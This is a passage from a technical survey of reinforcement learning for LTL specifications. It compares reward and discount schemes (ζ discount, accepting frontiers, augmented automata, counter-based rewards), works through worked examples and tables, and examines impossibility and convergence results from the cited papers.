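Q(s, x) ← (1 − α)Q(s, x) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, ·)),

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions in s′. Without discounting, the estimates can go badly wrong. In their example, α and ζ are both 1/2 and γ is 1. One action takes an accepting transition, and if the coin doesn't end the run, the agent returns to the same state or falls into a dead end, with equal probability. A second action only waits. The true success probability v satisfies v = 1/2 + v/4, so it is 2/3.

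A lucky series of successes can push the first action's estimate close to 1. If the agent then waits several times, the waiting action's estimate rises almost as high. The waiting estimate can never fall, because each update moves it towards the larger of the two estimates. With a reward of 1 per acceptance, the estimates almost surely grow without limit, although the true expected total is 4/3 and no policy satisfies the formula with positive probability. A discount factor below 1 prevents this, and if the factor is close enough to 1, the policy that maximises the discounted total also maximises the undiscounted total.

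Hahn and colleagues then compared four reward schemes on 11 models with γ = 0.99999: a single reward in the success state, a reward of 1 per acceptance until the run stops, the ζ discount, and a constant reward of 1 per acceptance with no coin. They varied ζ, the learning rate, the amount of random exploration, and the number and length of episodes. The experiments took 207,900 runs and over 100 days of computing time.

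To pick the best settings, they first kept those whose learned value at the start state was within 5 per cent of the highest. A designer can apply this test without knowing the MDP. They then used a model checker to keep only settings whose policies came within 1 per cent of the highest satisfaction probability. The table gives the time in seconds for the fastest setting that passed both tests. A dagger means the fastest setting to pass the first test failed the second.

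| Model | Product states | Success state | 1 per acceptance until stop | ζ discount | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twoPairs | 16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| riskReward | 8 | 0.05† | 0.30 | 0.07† | 0.97 |
| deferred | 41 | 0.11 | 0.23† | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| grid5x5 | 75 | 1.56 | 7.34† | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| trafficNtk | 462 | 0.09† | 0.73 | 0.14† | 2.11 |
| windy | 240 | 3.64† | 35.18† | 1.14 | 18.64 |
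| windyKing | 256 | 1.02 | 20.69† | 1.30 | 36.77 |
| windyStoch | 260 | 52.28† | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| frozenSmall | 48 | 0.48† | 1.08† | 0.38 | 8.74 |
| frozenLarge | 192 | 0.94 | 8.98† | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| othergrid6 | 352 | 1.17† | 12.77† | 1.70 | 44.58 |

The success state and the ζ discount were about equally fast on most models, but the ζ discount was 12 times faster on windyStoch. Its highest values also pointed to a good policy more reliably, with two daggers against the success state's six, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to its lower variance. Giving a reward of 1 per acceptance until the run stops worked poorly with Q-learning despite the early feedback, because the learner overestimated the value by a factor of up to about 3.5. Hahn and colleagues don't know whether other learning algorithms would have the same problem.

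The constant reward has no daggers, but this does not make it safe. In riskReward, the agent can accept at every step with probability 0.9 or at every second step with probability 1. The first option earns more under the constant reward, but the selected policy took the second. Hahn and colleagues conclude that Q-learning had not converged to the reward-maximising policy.

The times are for the best setting found in a large search, with three runs per setting, so a designer who has to guess the settings should expect longer times. The comparison also hardly tests the threshold for ζ, because only frozenSmall has a best satisfaction probability below 1, and its task is simply to reach a goal.

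### Several accepting sets

Some translations, including the one by Sickert and colleagues, can produce a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets F₁, …, Fₙ and accepts a word if its run visits every set infinitely often. The patrol task then needs only one safe state and a trap. Reading a in the safe state counts as a visit to F₁, and reading b counts as a visit to F₂.

A designer can convert a generalized Büchi automaton into an ordinary one that checks for visits to the accepting sets in a fixed order. With the three-state patrol automaton, for example, a robot that reaches b first gets no credit for it. Rewarding every visit to any set would give more feedback, but the robot could then collect reward forever by staying at a.

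Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, pay only for sets that the agent still has to visit. The software keeps a list of these sets, called the accepting frontier:

1. At the start, the frontier contains all n sets.
2. When the automaton visits a set in the frontier, the agent receives a positive reward and the software removes the set.
3. If it was the last set in the frontier, the software refills the frontier with all the sets except the one just visited.

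In the patrol task, the robot receives a reward for its first visit to a, then no reward for further visits to a until it has been to b. The rule also rewards partial progress. If c blocked the whole middle column, no policy could satisfy the formula, but the robot would still receive one reward for reaching a. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that in such cases their method finds a policy that visits as many different accepting sets as possible.

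The reward depends on the frontier, but the product state (s, q) does not include it. While the patrol robot stays safe, the automaton stays in its one safe state, so the product is just the grid. No policy that assigns a single command to each cell can patrol it.

Hasanbeig and colleagues offer a proof that the current automaton state determines the frontier, so the frontier would not need to be stored. The patrol automaton is a counterexample, because its safe state can occur with F₁, F₂ or both in the frontier. Their proof orders the G-subformulas and assumes that the automaton checks them in that order. But GF a and GF b are independent, and the robot can visit either place first.

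They also claim that their reward maximises the satisfaction probability. Their proof takes a policy's expected return to be its probability of reaching an accepting end component times a factor that depends only on the state, but the factor also depends on how often the policy earns rewards. With one accepting set there is nothing to track, so the frontier reward is a fixed reward for each acceptance, and the agent chooses route B in the two-route example. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention but do not pursue a discount that applies only when the agent earns a reward. With one accepting set this is the ζ discount, which does guarantee the maximum satisfaction probability for a large enough ζ.

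### Remembering which sets the agent has visited

Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, augment the automaton with a record of which accepting sets F₁, …, Fₙ it has visited. Each state of the augmented automaton is a pair (x, v), where x is a state of the original automaton and v is a list of n bits. Bit j changes from 0 to 1 when the automaton visits Fⱼ, and all bits return to 0 once it has visited every set. The agent earns a reward for a visit to Fⱼ only if bit j was 0.

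Their example is the patrol formula. Its augmented automaton has three safe states and a trap, which it enters on reading c:

| State | reads a | reads b | reads no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither visited (start) | a visited, **reward** | b visited, **reward** | neither visited |
| a visited | a visited | neither visited, **reward** | a visited |
| b visited | neither visited, **reward** | b visited | b visited |

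The robot can visit the two places in either order and earns two rewards per round. The patrol product grows from 75 states to 100. For n accepting sets, Oura and colleagues put the size of the augmented automaton at about (2ⁿ − 1)/n times that of the ordinary Büchi automaton, or 1.5 times for two sets, 6.2 for five and about 102 for ten.

Once a run has settled under a fixed policy on this product, it earns rewards for every accepting set or for none. If it kept visiting only some of the sets, the bits would never return to 0, and each of those sets could yield a reward only once more. A policy that never satisfies the formula therefore has a bounded total reward, while the total reward of one that satisfies it with positive probability grows without bound as the discount factor approaches 1.

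This argument proves less than it may seem to, because Oura and colleagues count a formula as satisfied if the satisfaction probability is greater than 0. They leave maximising that probability to future work. Route B of the two-route example would pass their test.

The test case is a robot that moves between a corridor and eight rooms. From the corridor it can try to enter any room, and it succeeds with probability 0.9. It must keep entering one room labelled a and another labelled b, and it must avoid four unsafe rooms. The robot learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.95, in 100 sessions of 1,000 episodes each. The augmented automaton and the ordinary Büchi automaton both led to policies that satisfied the formula, and learning converged faster with the augmented one. The graphs show average reward, which is higher with an automaton that gives a reward twice per round, so only the speed of convergence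 is comparable.

The frontier reward failed in the same environment. The product state was the same every time the robot was in the corridor, so the robot could not alternate between the two rooms. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) also uses this reward.

Other methods store the frontier too. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) tracks the unvisited sets alongside the automaton and resets them after each round. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2021) makes them a third component of the product state and trains neural networks on it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) keeps the accepting frontier and adds a second list of non-accepting states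 the agent has yet to visit in the current round.

The augmented automaton also works with ζ. A run earns at most n rewards between two resets of the bits, so it earns infinitely many only if it completes infinitely many rounds. Marking every rewarded transition as accepting therefore gives a Büchi automaton for the same formula, and the limit reachability theorem applies to it. The threshold for ζ may be higher, because a failing run can take more accepting transitions before it settles.

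### Comparing the schemes

The table leaves out the learner's own discount factor where a scheme uses ζ, although Q-learning needs one there as well.

| Scheme | When the agent earns a reward | Extra memory | Main parameter | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success state | once, after 1/(1 − ζ) acceptances on average | the state t | ζ | maximises satisfaction probability above an unknown threshold, or for any ζ if probability 1 is achievable |
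| 1 per acceptance until stop | at every acceptance | the state t | ζ | the same |
| ζ discount | at every acceptance | none | ζ | the same |
| Frontier outside the product state | at each set still to visit | a list that the policy cannot see | γ | none in general |
| Augmented automaton, fixed discount | at each set still to visit | up to 2ⁿ − 1 copies of the automaton | γ | positive satisfaction probability for γ close enough to 1 |
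| Augmented automaton with ζ discount | at each set still to visit | up to 2ⁿ − 1 copies of the automaton | ζ | the same as for the success state |

The choice also depends on the learning software. The success state works with any standard algorithm because the coin toss is part of the environment. The ζ discount gives earlier and steadier feedback, but the algorithm must allow the discount factor to change from step to step.

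## Setting the discount factors

With a discount factor below 1, a late success is worth less than an early one, so a learner may prefer a policy that is less likely to succeed. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.95. One route takes 40 steps and always succeeds. Another takes five steps and succeeds half the time. The first is worth 0.95⁴⁰, or 0.129, and the second is worth 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or 0.387, so the learner chooses the less reliable route.

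Discounting by 0.95 has the same effect as ending every run with probability 0.05 at each step. The learner maximises its chance of reaching the goal before this cut-off, and few runs last 40 steps. Discounting ranks the policies correctly once γ³⁵ exceeds 0.5, which requires a γ above 0.980. If the short route succeeded in 99 per cent of runs, γ would have to exceed 0.9997. The required factor therefore depends on how much longer the better policy takes and how much better it is, and a model-free learner has neither figure.

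The ζ discount avoids the problem by discounting only at accepting transitions. But Q-learning can fail when the other transitions are not discounted, so in practice the designer sets two discount factors, one for accepting transitions and one for the rest.

### A separate factor for accepting states

Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme gives a reward of 1 − γ_B at each accepting state of the product and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. At every other state, it gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ. The factor γ_B plays the role of ζ. A run that visited only accepting states would earn (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, so the designer can read a policy's value as an estimate of its satisfaction probability. In their grid test, they report visible errors in the estimates for two cells next to danger. A run from either cell earns about 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so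 the estimates fluctuate.

They prove in their main theorem that the value of every memoryless policy on the product approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. This condition alone would let γ_B stay at 0.9, and the earlier policy that accepts three times and then fails would keep a value of up to 0.271. The proof therefore also requires γ_B to approach 1, but more slowly than γ.

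The proof traps the value V between two bounds. Let P be the policy's satisfaction probability. A successful run takes m steps on average to reach an accepting state that it will keep visiting, and then spends n steps on average between one visit and the next. A failing run takes m′ steps on average to settle where it can no longer accept. Then

γ^m · P / (1 + nγ_B(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)) ≤ V ≤ P + (1 − γ_B^m′)(1 − P).

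The lower bound accounts for the reward that successful runs lose through delay, and the upper bound accounts for the reward that failing runs can collect before they fail. Both bounds tend to P. So, as with ζ, above some threshold that the learner doesn't know, the policy with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability.

The earlier choice between two routes shows why the factors must differ. Route A is certain to accept every ten steps, while route B accepts at every step but only with probability 0.5.

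| γ_B | γ | Value of A | Value of B | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.095 | 0.495 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.4995 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.509 | 0.495 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.916 | 0.4995 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.4995 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.500 | A |

Raising both factors together barely helps, because equal factors reduce the scheme to the constant reward. Raising γ_B alone can do harm. At γ = 0.99, the learner chooses correctly with γ_B = 0.9 but wrongly with γ_B = 0.99. The last row shows the factors that Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments.

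The lower bound also shows how γ depends on the length of the accepting cycle. The next table gives the γ that guarantees a value of at least 0.9 at an accepting state that the agent always returns to.

| Average steps per cycle | γ needed if γ_B = 0.9 | γ needed if γ_B = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9987 | 0.99988 |
| 100 | 0.99988 | 0.999989 |
| 1,000 | 0.999988 | 0.9999989 |

A cycle ten times as long needs a 1 − γ about one tenth the size. The guarantee depends only on the average cycle length, because a cycle of varying length loses no more value than a regular one with the same average. The patrol robot's moves sometimes fail, but its round takes ten steps on average, so it belongs in the first row.

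### No discount between acceptances

Setting γ to 1 removes m and n from the lower bound, so every successful run gets the same return however slowly it proceeds. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, call this eventual discounting. They give a reward of 1 at each accepting state instead of 1 − γ_B, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies, so their scheme is equivalent to the ζ discount.

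They motivate it with a variant of the two-route example, in which the certain route accepts at every second step and the risky one succeeds with probability α. They state that under any single discount factor, the learner takes the risky route whenever α exceeds 1/2. But their formula gives the condition α > 1/(1 + γ). At α = 0.6, a learner with γ below 2/3 still takes the certain route, so the statement is true only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Lowering the factor doesn't solve the problem, because a low factor fails as soon as the better route takes longer to start, as in the 40-step example.

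Their new result is a bound on the loss at any given γ_B, where Bozkurt and colleagues prove only that a threshold exists. Let O be the largest number of acceptances that any policy collects, on average, on its failing runs. The satisfaction probability of the learned policy then falls short of the best by at most

2 · log(1/γ_B) · O.

The argument behind the ζ threshold gives a simpler bound, (1 − γ_B) · O, which is less than half the published one because a policy's value, multiplied by 1 − γ_B, can exceed its satisfaction probability but never fall below it. With ten acceptances per failing run and γ_B = 0.99, the learner loses at most 0.1 in satisfaction probability under this bound, compared with 0.2 under the published one.

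O is finite when the agent chooses among finitely many policies. This is possible in a finite product because deterministic memoryless policies suffice there. With infinitely many policies, O can be infinite. Suppose the agent can leave an accepting loop for a trap with any positive probability p at each step. It then always fails eventually, but only after about 1/p acceptances, and p can be arbitrarily small. Voloshin and colleagues describe such policies as indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe".

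They add that the number of policies is always finite in practice because computers have finite precision. The theorem then holds, but it isn't useful. If p can be as small as 2⁻⁵⁰, O is about 10¹⁵, and the bound is vacuous unless 1 − γ_B is smaller than 10⁻¹⁵.

Their experiments don't test the discount either. They compare learning with and without a replay method that reuses each run with other automaton states, and they use eventual discounting in both cases.

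### A rejecting loop can have any value

Many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value equal to its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that this equation can have many solutions when γ = 1. It lists four earlier papers that allow γ = 1, including the one on eventual discounting.

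Their example has three states. From s₁, action α leads to s₂, an accepting state with a loop to itself, and action β leads to s₃, a non-accepting state with a loop to itself. The equations for the two loops are

V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂) and V(s₃) = γV(s₃).

The first equation gives V(s₂) = 1. If γ is below 1, the second gives V(s₃) = 0. If γ is 1, the second becomes V(s₃) = V(s₃), which is true for any value. A learner whose estimate of V(s₃) is 2 will then choose β and never satisfy the formula, and no later update will correct the estimate.

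Xuan and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy with γ = 1, the equation has a unique and correct solution once every state in a rejecting class has value 0. A rejecting class is a set of non-accepting states in which the policy's runs can settle. In an accepting class, the equation's only solution is 1 for every state, because each visit to an accepting state multiplies the later value by γ_B. The values in these classes then determine the values of all the states that lead into them.

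A model-free learner cannot set the values in rejecting classes to 0 directly, because it doesn't know where those classes are. It can instead start with every value at 0, and the estimates in rejecting classes will stay there because those classes give no reward. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* proves that repeated Bellman updates from this start converge to the true values of a fixed policy. When γ = 1, a single sweep over the states may not reduce the largest error, but enough sweeps always do, because every state outside the rejecting classes eventually leads to an accepting state, where the error is discounted, or to a rejecting class, where the error is 0.

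The paper tests this on a chain in which s_c leads to s_b, and s_b and the accepting state s_a lead to each other. With γ_B = 0.99, the largest error falls from 1 to 0.99 in three sweeps, then shrinks by 1 per cent every two sweeps. The proven rate is far too conservative for larger problems. With 40 non-accepting states outside the rejecting classes and a smallest transition probability of 0.2, it guarantees a reduction of only about one part in 10³⁰ every 41 sweeps.

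The convergence proof doesn't cover value iteration or Q-learning, in which the policy changes during the computation and new rejecting classes can appear. Exact value iteration still converges if it starts from 0, because its estimate after k sweeps is then the best expected return that any policy can collect in k steps. Since no reward is negative, this estimate never decreases as k grows, and its limit is the optimal value. The argument doesn't extend to Q-learning, which can overestimate values after a series of lucky outcomes, as in the earlier example with the waiting action.

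High initial values are even more dangerous. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if all estimates start at 1, undiscounted Q-learning can never lower any of them. The same is true here at γ = 1, because an accepting state's update gives 1 − γ_B + γ_B = 1 and every other update copies a 1. Every policy then appears to satisfy the specification with probability 1.

A γ slightly below 1 makes the solution unique, but Q-learning may take very long to correct a bad initial estimate. In a non-accepting loop, each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ), where α is now the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate falls to a tenth of its initial value after about 2,300 updates. With γ = 0.99999, this takes about 2.3 million updates.

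These results matter more for neural networks, which cannot keep the estimates in rejecting classes at 0. Even if a network's output starts at 0 everywhere, an update that raises one state's value also changes the values of similar states, some of which may belong to a rejecting loop. The convergence result assumes a table with a separate entry for each state. A designer who trains a network should therefore keep γ below 1, or use returns summed along whole runs instead of the network's estimate for the next state.

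### Rewards that grow with the number of acceptances

According to the doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, existing guarantees leave it unclear how to choose the parameters in practice. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, give explicit formulas and a more flexible reward. They add a counter n to the product state. The counter starts at 0, rises by 1 at each acceptance and stops at a maximum K. An acceptance at count n earns R_n and multiplies later rewards by 1 − R_n, where each R_n is at most U. Non-accepting steps apply γ as before, so the scheme is identical to that of Bozkurt and colleagues when K = 0 and U = 1 − γ_B.

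The rewards can vary because each reward R_n comes with a matching discount of 1 − R_n. If the rest of the run is worth 1, the total at an acceptance is R_n + (1 − R_n) · 1 = 1. The designer can therefore give small rewards for the first few acceptances, since a run may have these and still fail the specification, and larger rewards for later ones.

Shao and Kwiatkowska illustrate this with the task FG a ∧ G ¬c on a small grid. From the start, the robot can go up through a corridor of nine cells labelled a to a dead end without that label. It can also go down to a gate, which lets it through with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops it into c. After the gate, the robot has a long walk to a cell labelled a, where it can stay forever. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the task is 0.8, but the corridor yields about ten acceptances almost at once.

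With a constant reward of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the corridor is worth 0.64 and the gate 0.72, so the gate is the right choice by only a small margin. In the experiments, the reward instead grows in equal steps from 0 to 0.1 over ten acceptances. This lowers the corridor's value to below 0.4 and leaves the gate's at about 0.7.

Their optimality theorem has the same form as the earlier ones. For every product, there are a U and a γ for which the best policy for the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The theorem covers all rewards between 0 and U, but this range is too wide when γ is below 1. The counter stays at K for the rest of a long run, so R_K plays the role of 1 − γ_B. If R_K were 0.0001 with γ = 0.99, route A would be worth about 0.001 and the learner would choose route B. Their experiments avoid this because R_K equals U.

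Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest setting U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D), where C is the expected number of acceptances before a failing run settles, D is the expected number of non-accepting states before a successful run settles, and N is the expected number of steps between acceptances afterwards. On the gate task, C and D are about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. They call this sufficient to guarantee optimality, though in their appendix they also assume that the best policy leads the next best by about 0.5.

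The lead on the gate task is 0.8, and the formulas still fail there with a constant reward. At these settings the corridor has a value of 0.62 and the gate only 0.48. The theorem permits this because the formulas' bounds allow a failing policy a return of up to 0.65 and guarantee only 0.36 for a policy that always succeeds. The formulas give the right order of magnitude, but a designer should choose a considerably smaller U and larger γ.

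If C, D and N are unknown, Shao and Kwiatkowska propose replacing C and D with the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, and N with the number of states. These are not valid upper limits either. Suppose a fair coin decides each move in a chain of 11 states. Heads takes the agent one state further, and tails sends it back to the beginning. Their limit is 22 steps, but reaching the end takes ten heads in a row, which needs 2,046 tosses on average.

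To save time, their Q-learning algorithm leaves the counter out of its table, although the rewards depend on it. This resembles the hidden frontier list that misled the patrol robot, but it does less damage because the counter never affects where the agent goes next. The update for a state, averaged over the counts at which the agent visits it, therefore still pairs some reward R between 0 and U with the discount 1 − R. But the average depends on how the agent explores, so their claim that the table converges to the values for a count of 0 is doubtful.

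The experiments covered three versions of the method: one with the counter, one with updates for all automaton states after each step, and one with both. Each experiment ran 100 times, and the model checker PRISM computed the exact satisfaction probability every 10,000 training steps.

- On the gate task, the combined version did best. The methods of Bozkurt and colleagues and of Hahn and colleagues learned more slowly, and that of Hasanbeig and colleagues did not converge to the best policy.
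- On an 8 × 8 frozen lake, the robot had to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole. The two versions with extra updates converged after about 150,000 steps. The three older methods had barely begun to converge at 1.2 million.
- In an office with icy patches and two alternative patrols, the combined version found the optimal policy in 27.5 seconds, compared with 70.2 for the extra updates alone and 96.8 for the counter alone.

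The extra updates account for most of the gain on the lake. The comparison with older methods is less certain because each ran with one or two fixed settings. For the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, these were γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, much lower than the values in the original paper. With these settings, the margin on the gate task was narrow, at 0.72 to 0.64.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also varied the parameters on the gate task. With U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9, the learner failed to find the best policy. Safer values, U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm. They changed one parameter at a time on one small task, where the agent accepts at every step once it has arrived, so the test provides little evidence about tasks with long cycles.

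### Choosing the values

No setting is right for every MDP, but the bounds suggest an order in which to choose.

1. Estimate the number of steps in an accepting cycle and the number of steps needed to reach it. For the patrol robot, a cycle takes about ten.
2. Choose γ_B from the number of acceptances on failing runs. If runs that end in the automaton's trap typically accept ten times first, γ_B = 0.99 limits the resulting loss to about 0.1. Training runs give only a rough figure, because they miss policies that the agent has not tried.
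3. Choose γ so that the cycle length times 1 − γ is at most a tenth of 1 − γ_B. For the patrol robot with γ_B = 0.99, this gives a γ of 0.9999. The number of steps needed to reach the cycle, times 1 − γ, should also be small.
4. Start all estimates at 0, and keep γ below 1 if the algorithm relies on the Bellman equation.
5. Train, and measure the satisfaction probability of the learned policy. Then halve 1 − γ_B, divide 1 − γ by four, and train again. This keeps the ratio between them shrinking, as the limit theorem requires. If the measured probability stays the same over several rounds, the setting is probably adequate.

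Starting with extreme values would slow learning. With γ_B = 0.9999, a single acceptance moves an estimate that starts at 0 by at most 0.0001, a change that random variation elsewhere can easily hide.

Comparing the learned value at the start state with the measured satisfaction probability reveals several faults.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The value is well above the probability | failing runs earn too much, or high initial estimates have not faded | raise γ_B and γ, or restart from 0 |
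| The value is well below the probability | γ is too low for the cycle, or the software treats the end of an episode as the end of the task | raise γ, or use the estimate for the last state instead of 0 |
| A higher γ_B gives a worse policy | γ did not rise with it | raise γ further |
| Dead ends have values near 1 | γ is 1 or almost 1, and the estimates started high | restart from 0 |

In a 200-step episode with γ_B = 0.99, the patrol robot collects only about 0.18 in reward. If the software assigns no value to the steps after the episode ends, the estimated satisfaction probability stays near 0.18, even though the policy's true probability is 1.

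A bad setting can also produce no symptoms. At γ_B = γ = 0.99, the agent takes route B, whose value of 0.495 almost equals its satisfaction probability of 0.5. The error is in the value of route A, which the agent no longer takes, and only retraining with a higher γ reveals it.

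## Whether any fixed discounted reward can reproduce a formula

The retraining rounds would be unnecessary if one reward and one discount factor worked for all transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no such pair exists in general, even when the agent only has to reach a goal once.

In this framework, the learner knows the states S, the actions A, the start state s₀ and the labelling L. It can reset a simulator and take steps in it, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities P. An optimality-preserving translation is a computable function that takes S, A, s₀, L and the formula and returns a reward and a discount factor. For every P, any policy that maximises the expected return from this reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

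This leaves the designer a lot of freedom. The reward can depend on the whole history and on the names of the states, its values need not equal probabilities, and it can rank the suboptimal policies in any order. The designer only has to fix it before knowing how likely each move is.

### Two MDPs that no discounted reward can serve

The proof uses the formula F goal and an MDP with a start state, a goal, a waiting room and a dead end. From the start, "jump" leads to the goal with probability r and otherwise to the dead end. "Wait" leads to the waiting room, and from there the robot moves to the goal with probability p at each step.

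| Version | r | p | Jumping reaches the goal with probability | Waiting reaches the goal with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | slightly below 1 | slightly above 0 | r | 1 |

Suppose that some reward with a discount factor γ below 1 gives the right policy in both versions. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Let J be the return of the run that jumps to the goal and stays there, and B the return of the run that stays in the waiting room forever. In version 1, J must exceed B by some amount D > 0. The values for version 2 then follow in three steps:

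1. Choose a number of steps t so large that all later rewards together add at most D/4 to any return.
2. Choose p so small that the robot leaves the room within t steps with probability at most (1 − γ)D/4. Such early exits also add at most D/4, so waiting has an expected return of at most B + D/2.
3. Choose r so close to 1 that jumping still has an expected return of at least J − D/4, which equals B + 3D/4.

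Jumping therefore has the higher return in version 2, although only waiting reaches the goal with probability 1. Rewarding the robot for entering the waiting room does not fix this, because a reward large enough to outweigh a jump with r = 0.9 would also send the robot there when p is 0 and the room has no exit. Alur and colleagues point out that the proof does not depend on the finite memory of a reward machine, and that a small change adapts it to safety formulas such as G ¬c.

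### One parameter for each MDP, or one for all

The limit theorems for ζ and γ are consistent with this result. They guarantee that each MDP has a threshold above which the learned policy is right. A translation would need a single value above the thresholds of all MDPs, and there may be none.

In the waiting room example, with r = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival at the goal, jumping is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth γp/(1 − γ + γp). The learner therefore waits only if γ > 9/(9 + p), a threshold that rises toward 1 as p falls toward 0.

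The threshold for ζ doesn't depend on p in this MDP, because waiting satisfies the formula with probability 1, so every ζ works. The threshold does depend on p in an MDP where a loop contains one accepting transition, after which the agent falls into a trap with probability p. An agent that keeps looping almost surely fails. If the alternative to looping succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes no accepting transitions on failing runs, ζ must exceed 1/(1 + 9p).

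| p | γ needed for the waiting room | ζ needed for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.526 |
| 0.01 | 0.9989 | 0.917 |
| 0.001 | 0.99989 | 0.9911 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999989 | 0.99910 |

Both thresholds tend to 1 as p tends to 0. At p = 0, the correct choice becomes jumping in the first MDP and looping in the second.

With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 on arrival at the goal, the expected return equals the probability of reaching it, for every p. The impossibility proof doesn't cover this case, because it depends on late rewards being discounted toward zero. But the standard convergence proofs for Q-learning rely on a discount factor below 1.

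### Changing the MDP as well as the reward

Adding the success state and its coin toss is more than a translation, because it changes the MDP itself. Alur and colleagues call such a construction a sampling-based reduction if software can simulate the changed MDP by taking steps in the original one, without knowing P. They left open whether such a reduction can preserve optimal policies for every LTL formula and every P. Later work found such a reduction for long-run average reward. For discounted reward, the answer is no, by an argument that starts from a safety example.

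A robot starts in a safe cell and must avoid danger forever. "Stay" keeps it there with probability 1 − δ and otherwise puts it in danger. "Run" takes it to a permanent shelter with probability δ and otherwise puts it in danger. If δ is 0, staying is always safe and running always fails. If δ is positive, however small, staying almost surely fails eventually, so the best policy is to run at once, and no policy is optimal in both cases.

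Suppose a reduction produced a finite altered MDP with a discounted reward. That MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so one of them must be optimal for a sequence of values of δ that shrinks to 0. Discounted returns change continuously with the probabilities, so the same policy is also optimal at δ = 0. The corresponding policy for the robot would then have to be optimal both with and without the leak, which is impossible.

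Alur and colleagues use a similar example to prove a narrower result, that no robust reduction to discounted reward exists if each simulated step takes at most one real step. In a robust reduction, a nearly optimal policy for the reward must also be nearly optimal for the formula.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves that learning in arbitrary MDPs can be guaranteed after finitely many samples only if the formula is decidable within a fixed number of steps. For other formulas, such a guarantee requires the designer to know something about the MDP in advance.

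A known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities lets a learner find the end components with any desired confidence and estimate the remaining probabilities well enough to plan. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, a learner that has tried an action 459 times has at most a 1 per cent chance of having missed any particular outcome. If the bound is 0.0001, it needs 46,050 tries for the same guarantee.

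The same bound gives an explicit ζ, but it is too close to 1 to be useful. In a product with n states and smallest probability p, every deterministic memoryless policy settles within n/pⁿ steps on average, so the loss in satisfaction probability is at most (1 − ζ)n/pⁿ. For the patrol robot, with 75 states and p = 0.2, 1 − ζ would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁶ for this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.05.

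Bounds on the relevant times are much more useful. Suppose that some optimal policy reaches its accepting cycle within 100 steps on average and then accepts every ten steps, and that under every policy, failing runs settle within ten steps on average. The bounds of Bozkurt and colleagues then keep the loss below 0.07 for γ_B = 0.995 and γ = 0.99999. With these discount factors fixed, algorithms for discounted rewards can give finite-sample guarantees. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Fu and Topcu that relies on a similar quantity, the time until the MDP reaches a steady state.

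Without such knowledge, the learner can raise its parameters on a schedule, as in the retraining rounds, and will eventually pass the MDP's threshold. If it collects enough data at every stage, its policies become optimal, but it never learns that they have. After a million steps, the data may barely distinguish an MDP in which the current policy is optimal from one in which an extra transition of probability 10⁻⁹ makes it suboptimal. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit.

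### Halving the guess at every stage

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, published an algorithm in May that schedules a guess about the MDP instead of a discount factor. At stage k it sets three quantities to 2⁻ᵏ: the assumed smallest transition probability, the error allowed in the probability of reaching the goal, and the allowed chance that the stage fails. Each stage has four steps:

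1. The learner simulates runs, mostly with the best actions from the previous stage and sometimes with random ones, and counts the transitions.
2. It looks for end components. It accepts a candidate once it has tried the actions inside it so often that an exit with the assumed probability would very likely have appeared.
3. It merges each end component into a single state and gives the option of staying there a value of 0, unless the component contains a goal.
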